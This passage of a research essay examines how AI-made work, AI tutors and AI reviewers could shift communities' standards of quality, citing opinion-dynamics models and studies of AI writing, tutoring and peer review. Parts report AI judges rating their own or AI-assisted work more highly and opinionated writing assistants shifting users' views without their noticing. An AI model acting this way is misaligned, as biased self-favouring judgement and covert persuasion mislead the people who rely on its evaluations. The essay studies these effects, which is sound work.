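After ten rounds the standard is nearly the same in both cases, so measuring it early would not show which case the community was in. The AI also doesn't need to make most of the work, because its share changes how fast the standard moves but not where it ends up. The gap halves about every 101 rounds if the AI makes 10 per cent of the work, and about every 14 if it makes 60 per cent.

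The standard and human work both converge on the AI's work because the model keeps the AI's work fixed at 1. Each round moves the standard towards a mixture of human and AI work, and moves human work towards the standard. This process can stop only when the standard, the human work and the AI's work all agree. Tracing the influence backwards also shows why. A human author took her style from the standard, which came from earlier work by the AI or by humans who had followed a still earlier standard. After many rounds, almost every such chain ends at the AI, whose work doesn't follow the standard.

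The same result appears in opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how views spread through networks. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. A stubborn agent influences others' opinions but never changes its own. In *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020) prove that everyone's opinion converges to that of a single stubborn agent, even when people express their opinions at random. They also show that people herd behind an agent whose opinion drifts. So if a new version of the AI had a different style for reasons unrelated to the community's own judgement, the community would still be pulled towards it.

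When several people are stubborn, their opinions alone determine where everybody ends up (*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, 2017). In the simplest case, a person who listens equally to two stubborn neighbours settles halfway between their opinions. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, extend the analysis to partly stubborn people, who give some weight to their initial opinion in every round. Opinions then settle on mixtures of the initial opinions of everyone who is at all stubborn.

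This suggests how humans could keep some influence. If human authors aimed for a point halfway between their original style and the current standard, r would stop at 0.46. If instead a tenth of all work came from people who always stayed at 0, while other humans kept imitating, r would stop at 0.75, because the AI's style is also fixed and it produces three times as much work as those people. However, in simulations in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), the long-run average opinion still shifts towards the AI's bias when people hold to their starting views to varying degrees and sometimes use AI to express their opinions.

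Real AI systems adapt because developers retrain them on what people write and prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* therefore treats the AI as a stubborn agent with a moving anchor that tracks its users' past. If the AI in the model also moved towards r by a hundredth of the gap in each round, they would all converge at 0.71. If it moved by a tenth, as the humans do, they would converge at 0.20. The side that moves more slowly has more influence, so it matters a good deal whether developers retrain on what a community now admires or on what the AI helped to produce.

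The model leaves out quality, argument and deliberate refusal, all of which matter in a real practice. It also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. The gap would halve in under three years if there were one round a month, but halving it would take most of a career if there were one a year.

### How much AI work do people see, and how do they receive it?

The best recent figures on volume come from social media. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40 per cent of long posts on LinkedIn. Their own detector put 23 per cent of posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in its most AI-like class. It also put nearly 7 per cent of posts from before ChatGPT in that class, which must be false positives. Correcting for that error rate leaves roughly 18 per cent, or more if the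 detector missed some AI-written posts. Other researchers have used detectors to trace AI writing in scientific manuscripts and self-published books.

People must notice and remember work before it enters the exemplar pool, so volume alone isn't enough. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) recounts that Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" AI-generated tracks, which will hardly serve as anyone's model. The LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues is more informative here because it measured response. It scored 995,629 posts for AI use on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared posts by the same author. A rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 gained 5.6 per cent in engagement per post and posted 10.7 per cent more often, while those whose score fell by at least 0.1 lost 6.4 per cent in engagement.

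Greater length accounted for about 60 per cent of the association between AI use and engagement, and fewer links to other sites accounted for another third. The study is correlational, and authors who care most about attention may use more AI. Engagement is also a poor measure of admiration. But authors can see it, and anyone who imitates the successful posts, as the model requires, will write longer ones with fewer links, with or without an AI.

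A study of fiction tests judgements about quality more closely. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes compete with AI models at writing short passages in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that readers had no preference, and a higher ratio would mean that they preferred the AI passages.

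| How the AI worked | Writing quality, 28 trained writers as readers | Writing quality, 516 general readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| After further training on the author's complete works | 1.87 | 5.42 |

When AI was given only instructions, trained readers firmly rejected its prose and general readers mildly preferred it. Both groups preferred its prose after it was further trained on one author's books. This change seems to have come largely from removing recognisable AI habits. A detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions alone and 3 per cent of those written after further training. Among the instruction-only passages, trained readers liked the more detectable ones less, partly because of clichés and similar features. General readers did not rate detectable passages any lower.

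Experts' taste therefore protected the standard only while the AI had habits they could notice. The AI models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, which developers have long since replaced, so the experts' early resistance may already be out of date. But the second result is also encouraging, because each of the 30 specially trained models imitated a different author, so their success did not pull fiction towards a single style. The model's fixed a = 1 fits a dominant producer with one house style much better than one with 30 convincing voices.

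### What happens when AI edits human work?

The model counts human and AI work separately, but many people now run their own drafts through an AI before anyone else reads them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes the writing. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models from different companies, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar, so they could compare the AI revisions with the students' own.

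To compare meanings, the researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The students' revisions moved the embeddings short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them farther, in a shared direction, into a region that contained no human essays. This happened with all three companies' models, and the shift persisted when the models were asked to make minimal edits or correct the grammar. Even minimal edits removed between 31 and 56 per cent of the pronouns, as the models replaced personal experience with impersonal argument.

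Some edits changed the author's claim. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A model asked to fix the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to an AI. People who let the AI write much of the text felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who worked alone. Those who used the AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones. The shared direction thus comes from letting the AI produce the wording, and people can avoid it by writing the text themselves.

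In the model, if editing moved every human text a fifth of the way towards the AI's style, r would settle at 0.44 instead of 0.3, even if no author tried to follow the standard. The essays show a shift in writing, but not yet in what readers admire. They also cover only one topic and used small, cheap models.

Convergence might eventually be useful. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that AI first narrows the variety of human work, but that the resulting common forms move easily between fields and can be combined in new ways. An architect in Seoul could borrow a support system from a Berlin design because both used the same stylistic language. Ghafouri expects novelty to rise later, provided that people select and rework what the AI gives them instead of accepting it unchanged. These predictions are still untested, and the condition fails in the model, where humans drift towards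 whatever is current.

### When would a backlash hold the standard in place?

People do not always come to like what surrounds them. They also judge by contrast, so after a hundred polished AI essays, a rough, personal one may seem refreshing, but it may equally seem unfinished. The contrast helps the human essay only if readers see it as a different kind of essay with its own merits, rather than a weaker attempt at the usual kind. Boredom with AI essays could also help. Cutting notes that in laboratories liking can fall again after very many repetitions, although he doubts that this applies to exposures spread over years.

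A backlash against AI can also go too far. A novelist who avoids every device common in AI prose will give up some good ones, and the AI will still have influenced how she writes. A backlash like this also changes the community's standard, by pushing it away from the AI's style.

The most visible sign of resistance to AI work is the word "slop", an insult for low-quality, mass-produced AI content. The Cambridge Dictionary added this sense in 2025. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop and found that people mostly identified it by its defects, such as merged bodies, nonsensical plots, and an exit sign that read "expror". Many also distinguished slop from good AI work. The label should therefore keep bad work out of the exemplar pool, much as exposure to Kinkade's paintings lowered people's liking for them. But it gives people no reason to reject an AI's work once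 the defects are gone, and videos called slop can still draw huge audiences. One AI-made story about a family of cats had 186.5 million views.

Penalties for disclosed AI use go further, because they can apply to work of any quality. In research that Wu and colleagues review, people thought less of a message and its sender when they believed that AI had helped, and preferred the same artwork when they believed that a human had made it. Labels on TikTok reduced engagement. People found news headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true and written by humans. But readers are bad at recognising AI text unaided, so the penalty depends on disclosure. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 large social media platforms in 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI content. Disclosure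 requirements were among the most common measures, but they are weak if authors can ignore them undetected. At the time, China was the only country that required labels on every kind of AI content.

Even reliable labels might only slow the drift. Suppose readers halve the weight they give to AI work, so that its share of what shapes the standard falls from 30 to 15 per cent. If human authors keep imitating, r still ends at 1, but the gap halves about every 67 rounds instead of every 32. To keep r at 0 by discounting AI work, the community would have to leave it out of comparisons completely. That is hard to imagine in mathematics, where people need to use true theorems no matter who proved them.

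People who prefer human-made work may still judge it by standards they learned from AI work. A reader may pay extra for a novel because a person wrote it, and still expect the pace and polish she is used to from AI novels. In the two-quality example, the premium would add a fixed bonus to every human score, but the weights on A and B could still change.

The premium could matter more by supporting practitioners who refuse to follow the AI. In the model, their refusal stops the standard from moving all the way to the AI's. If they and the AI each made 30 per cent of the work, r would settle at 0.5. These practitioners need an income and an audience. Buyers who value human origin could provide both, as long as they also want work of the older kind, and not just work of the new kind with a human name on it.

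## How does teaching beginners pass on an AI's standards?

An AI that teaches many beginners could change a community's standards even if no established practitioner changes their mind. Practitioners who refuse to follow the AI can maintain a standard only while they are working. When they retire, beginners replace them, and what those beginners admire depends partly on who taught them.

### What a beginner learns besides skill

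A doctoral student in mathematics learns how to prove things, and also what to notice in a proof, such as an assumption the argument never uses. She learns what to be ashamed of, perhaps a proof that checks forty cases when one idea would cover them all, and which problems are worth three years of her life. Her supervisor may teach her all this without ever stating it, by wincing at the forty cases, or by remembering one of her questions a week later and forgetting the others.

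Education researchers call part of this "evaluative judgement", the ability to judge the quality of one's own and other people's work. RMIT University's *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output* divides it into understanding what quality is and being able to judge actual work. According to Wood's *Cultivating Evaluative Judgement through Learner-Orchestrated Feedback*, learners develop their sense of quality partly by comparing their own work with exemplars. So a tutor that supplies the exemplars also teaches, even unasked, what good work looks like.

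Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that weak preferences change most easily. If so, beginners should be easier to influence than more experienced mathematicians, because a first-year student has hardly any preferences about proofs.

### A standard can change without anyone changing their mind

Suppose that 4 per cent of a community's practitioners retire each year and beginners replace them. From some date on, 60 per cent of the beginners learn from an AI and keep its standards for life, while the rest learn the older standards from people. After t years, the share of practitioners who hold the AI's standards is

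Share = 0.6(1 − 0.96^t)

This assumes that all the human teachers keep the older standards, which can't last because some of the AI's pupils will become teachers. If the other 40 per cent of beginners instead adopt the standards of a practitioner picked at random, the share becomes 1 − 0.976^t.

| Years | Human teachers all keep the older standards | Human teachers are typical practitioners |
|---|---|---|
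| 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 33% | 38% |
| 44 | 50% | 66% |
| 100 | 59% | 91% |

The yearly change is largest in the first year, at 2.4 percentage points, and then shrinks, so an annual survey could easily miss it. In year 44, every practitioner could truthfully say that their own standards had never changed.

Suppose that in the earlier example of two qualities, A and B, older practitioners give A a weight of 0.4 and AI-taught practitioners give it 0.6. The community's average weight for A then reaches 0.5, where AI and human work tie, after about 44 years in the first version and 29 in the second.

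Seniority would delay the effect. A prize committee whose members have at least twenty years' experience would follow the same curve twenty years late. The model assumes that beginners adopt an AI tutor's standards and keep them, which is the bigger uncertainty.

### Worked solutions, feedback and instruction

A worked solution shows a beginner what a finished piece should look like. For *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with more than 7,000 people. Participants had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing and later rewrote a cover letter without help. In one experiment, some people only looked at a letter that an AI had rewritten. They improved as much as people who had practised with the AI, and more than people who had practised alone. The advantage was still there a day later.

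Another of the experiments compared practice with an AI to feedback from professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. The AI's pupils scored higher on the final test, but the scorer was also an AI, GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the five principles. When people chose which of two letters would make them more likely to offer an interview, the two groups tied. Perhaps the AI's pupils had learnt to write letters that suited an AI scorer slightly better than a human reader. The interview choices may also have been too crude to show a small difference, and human raters who applied the same principles largely agreed with GPT-4o. In any case, people had chosen the principles, so here the AI was mostly passing on a human standard.

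When a teacher gives feedback on a draft, the beginner commits to an answer before learning what the teacher thinks of it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment with the same sequence, although nobody in it was trying to teach. Participants glimpsed sets of twelve faces, judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. The AI called about 65 per cent of the sets sad, when only half were. The share that participants called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. People paired with other humans showed no such rise. An accurate AI improved people's judgement, so the same process can pass on a good standard or a bad one.

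Students may not know whether the standard they are learning is their teacher's or an AI's. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a trial in which teaching assistants on a large undergraduate course could adopt or rewrite comments that an AI suggested. The students knew that the teaching assistants had this tool but not which comments came from it, so they couldn't choose to give the AI's comments less weight. In this trial too, an AI scored the essays.

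When an AI teaches beginners general methods, their ideas may become more alike, even though they still do the work themselves. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this kind of teaching, with 1,100 participants. In one, people listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a tyre. Some saw ideas from an AI, some saw only strategies for finding their own ideas, and some had no help. When everyone later worked alone on a new object, neither kind of help had made people more original, and the strategies had left their ideas more alike. However, the AI had drawn its strategies from an existing brainstorming technique, and a human teacher who taught everyone that technique might have had the same effect.

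In a smaller study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over a week, some of them with ChatGPT. The users' gain in creativity disappeared once they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike.

### What writing assistants leave behind

Many beginners use AI as an assistant, and nobody has described it to them as a teacher. In their essay trial, Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to write with access to one. About half of those with access used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

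The researchers assigned access at random, but the participants decided how heavily to use it, so some heavy users may have started with weaker opinions. The trial also measured the essays, not what the participants later admired. Still, the heavy users reported losing their voice, which they could notice only because they already had one. A beginner who has always written with an AI might be just as satisfied with the essay and notice no loss.

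Some older experiments did look for effects on the writers' own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes in its review of such work that writers often don't notice this influence.

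An assistant can favour one style even if nobody designed it to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures. The AI's suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and saved the Americans more time than the Indians. A beginner whose taste already matches the AI's would find the work easier, which gives beginners a reason to adopt that taste.

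Language models may affect style more generally than they affect opinions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This finding is more reassuring for mathematics than for fiction, where style is much of what critics judge.

The best evidence that people keep an AI's habits when they work without it comes from speech. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found early signs of this in talks at machine learning conferences. Speakers often script their talks, though, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT favours in unscripted podcasts. Between 13 and 18 months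 after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 per cent more often than the researchers estimated they would have without ChatGPT.

Yakura's team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up a preference from an AI without being taught it or knowing they have it, though a preference for a word is very different from a standard of excellence.

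### Do AI-taught students judge quality differently?

Several recent trials measure how well students perform after learning with an AI. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils helped by an AI tutor solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates who used AI as a tutor still did better on an unaided test a week later, but the gains faded for those who had it write for them.

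None of this shows what the students would admire, since two students can prove the same theorems equally well and disagree about which are beautiful. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers taught people with an AI and then measured both their scores and how they later judged other people's work without help. Much of the research on AI feedback relies on short interventions and on students' own perceptions, according to *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026).

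The closest study is probably *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (Wu, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of marking 121 graduate research papers for qualities such as rigour and originality. Marking jointly with an AI cut the average gap with the experts' marks from 3.26 to 1.22. But the students had the AI's help while they marked, so the result doesn't show whether their own judgement had changed.

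Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a much simpler task and tested people after taking the AI away. Participants sorted images of supposed tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Some first worked with an AI that labelled the images correctly except for one type, which it always got wrong. When people then worked alone, those who had used the AI misclassified that type 18 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who had not. They also favoured the AI's mistaken label on evenly split images, which it had never labelled. More than half of them said they had noticed errors in its advice.

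Anyone who looked carefully could see the right answer in that task, but careful looking can't settle how much weight a community should give to completeness or surprise. A tutor's preferences might therefore last longer on such questions. On the other hand, the participants were new to the task and had only minutes of exposure, whereas students spend years in a field and argue with one another about it.

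### Do pupils outgrow an AI tutor?

Most good practitioners end up disagreeing with their teachers about something. In the first version of the replacement model, even if only 5 per cent of those who hold the AI's standards abandoned them each year, the AI's share would level off at 27 per cent instead of 60.

Some evidence suggests that people shed an AI's influence. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen below its expected level in science podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it became known as an AI word, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. But use of the less notorious words "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the correlation between human forecasters' errors and those of language models fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 after it. A change in the kinds of question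 asked could explain part of the fall.

In both cases, something helped people resist. The word "delve" was easy to spot, and events eventually show forecasters where they were wrong. A taste for large classifications is harder to spot, and no event will refute it. More often, pupils of human teachers outgrow them by meeting another teacher or by becoming better than the first. Pupils of an AI that keeps improving may never become better than it, just as Go professionals can't surpass the engines they train with.

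Learning from people first may not protect beginners either. In another experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who sorted forty images alone got about 7 per cent of the critical type wrong. When the biased AI then advised them, their error rate rose to 37 per cent, similar to that of people who had used it from the start.

### Could private tutors preserve more styles than a few schools?

A human school has to teach many pupils at once and often pushes them all toward one style. A private AI tutor could instead help a novelist who loves digressions to write better ones. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, the people who took only information or advice from AI showed that its help doesn't have to make everyone alike.

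A tutor can preserve variety and still move the standard. Suppose beginners' natural weights on A run evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, and a considerate tutor raises each by 0.1. The weights now run from 0.3 to 0.7, so the community is as varied as before, but its average has moved from 0.4 to 0.5.

Rival schools limit this kind of shift because their leanings partly cancel. If ten equally influential schools each lean by about 0.1 in unrelated directions, the community's average leaning will typically be about 0.03. Ten thousand copies of one tutor that leans by 0.1 all lean the same way, so their average is still 0.1. Real schools copy each other, so their leanings cancel less than in this example. Rival schools also let students see excellent teachers disagree, which shows them that the weights are open to argument.

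Many copies of one tutor would therefore remove most of the rivalry, no matter how much their conversations differed. The tutor could also influence beginners who never use it. In a network simulation by Yakura and colleagues, one committed source connected to many people spread its preferred word much further than an equally committed ordinary speaker did, and the word reached people who had no contact with the source.

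Competing companies might restore some rivalry, but Abdulhai's team tested models from three companies, and all of them pushed students' drafts in the same direction. Developers could also build tutors with deliberately different tastes, much as Chakrabarty's team trained 30 models to imitate 30 authors. A single tutor does have an advantage over a set of schools, because its developer can correct a bad leaning for every pupil at once. But an update could introduce a new leaning just as quickly, and beginners who had only had one teacher would have little to compare it with.

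## What changes when AI systems review, rank and select the work?

A pupil who has outgrown her AI tutor still needs somebody to accept her papers. Whoever reviews, ranks and selects new work decides what other people see, and only work they see can become an example for them. An AI that selects work can therefore change a canon even if it never produces a theorem or a novel.

AI systems can review, rank and select work at several points. An editor can use one to screen submissions, so a rejected paper may never reach a human reader. A conference can use one as a reviewer, and a prize committee can use one to draw up its shortlist. Search engines and recommendation systems rank finished work, and few readers look far down the list. Developers also use AI judges to grade other models during training. Tong and colleagues, for example, used a model called Scientific Judge to reward another,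 Scientific Thinker, for its ideas. The judge's preferences then shape the trained model's work before anyone other than the developer sees it.

Selection can change the standard a community applies before anyone's taste has changed. In the example of two qualities, A and B, suppose practitioners still give A a weight of 0.4, while the AI that selects their reading gives it 0.6. The practitioners would prefer the human work, by 7.2 to 6.6, but the AI scores the AI work higher, by 7.4 to 6.8, so the practitioners read the AI work.

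### How a small bias adds up

Suppose a journal accepts every submission that scores above a fixed threshold, and a quarter of them do. AI-assisted and human work are equally good, and their scores follow the same bell curve. The reviewers then develop a slight preference for AI-assisted work, which raises its scores by 0.2 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

The cut-off is 0.67 standard deviations above the average. For AI-assisted work the preference lowers it in effect to 0.47, and about 32 per cent of the curve lies above that point. If AI-assisted work makes up 30 per cent of submissions, its share of the accepted work is

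(0.30 × 0.32) / (0.30 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.25) ≈ 35 per cent

The journal now accepts 27 per cent of submissions instead of 25. If it raised the cut-off to get back to 25, the acceptance rate for human work would fall to 23 per cent, and the AI-assisted share would hardly change. The preference affects only work close to the cut-off, which a reasonable reviewer could have accepted or rejected, so no decision is obviously bad.

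Authors learn from what a journal accepts. If the submissions in each round have the same mix as the work accepted in the round before, the ratio of AI-assisted to human work grows by a factor of about 1.27 every round. If only half of the submissions follow the accepted mix and the other half keep the original one, the ratio soon stops growing.

| Round | AI-assisted share of accepted work if all submissions follow it | Share if half of them do |
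|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 38% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% |
| 10 | 82% | 41% |

How closely authors follow the journal and how strict the selection is therefore matter as much as the size of the bias. A prize judge with the same preference who honours one work in a hundred would give about 42 per cent of the prizes to AI-assisted work in the first round, because a small shift has a larger effect at the far end of a bell curve. Prize-winning works are also the ones people are most likely to remember as models.

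### Do AI judges favour AI-assisted work?

The bias of 0.2 was an assumption, but there is reason to look for such a bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tend to rate their own text more highly than other text.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI ratings with expert opinion. The researchers had 26 language models propose hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own preprints, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings from the scientists. AI judges then rated the hypotheses using the same rubric. Their ratings never correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the AI judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale.

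The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 on average and the human ones 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 one-page research proposals by student teams, 36 of them written with AI. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, especially for broad applicability, while human reviewers saw essentially no difference in quality. AI-assisted and unassisted teams worked on the same research question in only one of the 20 cases, so GPT-4.1's higher scores may reflect the topics rather than the AI's contribution. Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human scores, but it often ranked pairs of proposals differently than people did. A conference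 could therefore find that an AI judge's scores are close to human scores and still select different work than human reviewers would.

In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched human-written ones. Thirteen people with graduate training then read the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of their judgments and the AI paper in 33.3 per cent. Choosing these pairs made disagreement likely, so the figures exaggerate how often people and AI reviewers would differ overall.

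Evidence from real peer review is more reassuring. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences. At first, AI-assisted reviewers seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. Compared with unassisted reviewers, they scored human papers 0.25 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38.

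But AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers of every kind. When Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers shrank to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. They found no clear favouritism among accepted papers.

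These figures can replace the assumed bias in the example. Individual ratings of human papers by unassisted reviewers had a standard deviation of 1.74 points, so the first estimate is a bias of about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the assumed 0.2, and the second is about 0.06. Even if every reviewer had the smaller bias, AI-assisted work that made up 30 per cent of submissions would make up only about 31.5 per cent of accepted work. With full imitation by authors, it would take about 13 rounds, instead of four, to reach half of what the journal accepts.

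The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different judges. Bao's team and Chen's team let AI systems judge alone, on short texts where wording matters a lot. Most of the reviews in the conference data involved a person who could overrule the AI. An AI's preferences may therefore have little effect while it assists a reviewer, but much more once a conference lets it decide.

### What do AI reviewers look for?

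A reviewer can change a community's standards without favouring any author, by weighting a paper's qualities differently. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 edition of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for the results. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI wrote 15,899 of the reviews in full and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector that produced these figures.

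*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram's detector on reviews of known origin. The detector caught 98.3 per cent of the reviews written entirely by AI and flagged none that people had written alone. But it labelled as AI-written 3.1 per cent of the reviews that people had written and an AI had only polished. At that rate, polished reviews would add only about one percentage point to the 21 per cent. Reviews that an AI had expanded from a person's notes could add more.

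Abdulhai and colleagues compared the standards in these reviews using about 9,000 papers, each with one review that the detector classed as fully human and one that it classed as fully AI-written. Their abstract gives the AI reviews' scores as "a full point higher", but the paper's results show averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, so the true difference is 0.3 points, or about 7 per cent. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram's own analysis did find a gap of about one point, but between kinds of paper, with AI reviews scoring fully human papers above fully AI-written ones, which is the opposite of self-preference.

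Higher scores from AI reviewers can affect a canon because some papers get an AI-written review and others don't. If every paper gained 0.3 points and the conference accepted the same number, it would accept the same papers. The uneven scoring works like a lottery, which is how *The AI Review Lottery*, a study of ICLR 2024, got its name. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the study found that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews were AI-assisted, and that such a review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 per cent.

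The reasons reviewers gave for their scores matter more. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely than AI reviewers to list poor clarity as a weakness, and 32 per cent more likely to discuss a paper's relevance. AI reviewers were 136 per cent more likely to mention reproducibility, and 84 per cent more likely to mention scalability, meaning whether a method still works on larger problems. Another AI, GPT-4o, sorted the comments into these categories, so some of the differences could come from how it classified them.

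A separate analysis, *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), found a similar pattern at ICLR, where AI-assisted reviews focused more on substance and replicability and less on originality and clarity. But the unassisted reviews came from earlier years, when the papers and reviewing fashions may have differed. It found little change at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, but most of the NeurIPS reviews it examined were of accepted papers.

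Reproducibility is a real merit, and many scientists would like reviewers to care about it more, so the change is easy to welcome. But nobody in the field chose the new weights. If AI systems made up 21 per cent of reviewers and gave quality A a weight of 0.6, while human reviewers still gave it 0.4, the average weight would rise from 0.4 to about 0.44.

The best experiment so far found that limited AI help for reviewers had almost no effect on acceptance rates or average scores. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, to one of two policies. One banned AI from reviewing altogether, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to assess the work. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of papers under one policy and 26.5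 per cent under the other, and average scores were nearly identical.

In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted to a use that it forbade. The looser policy still led to far more use of AI, so the result is good evidence that help with reading and polishing does not change average scores. It is weaker evidence about AI that judges the papers, which neither policy allowed. The conference could also have accepted different papers even though the average scores were equal.

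### A reviewer that people liked

The conference AAAI-26 went further and gave an AI system an official part in reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that entered full review, at a cost of under a dollar each. It checked each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, then criticised and revised it. The organisers clearly labelled these as AI reviews. They contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

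Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews did best at identifying technical errors, where they led by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and at raising points that people had not considered. Respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely than the human ones to overemphasise minor issues and make technical errors. The AI reviews were useful to 53.9 per cent of respondents and not useful to 20.2 per cent. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

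The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they planted flaws in published papers and counted how many the system detected. It caught 76 per cent of the errors in correctness but only 45 per cent of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53 per cent, so the system left some of the errors it had detected out of its final review.

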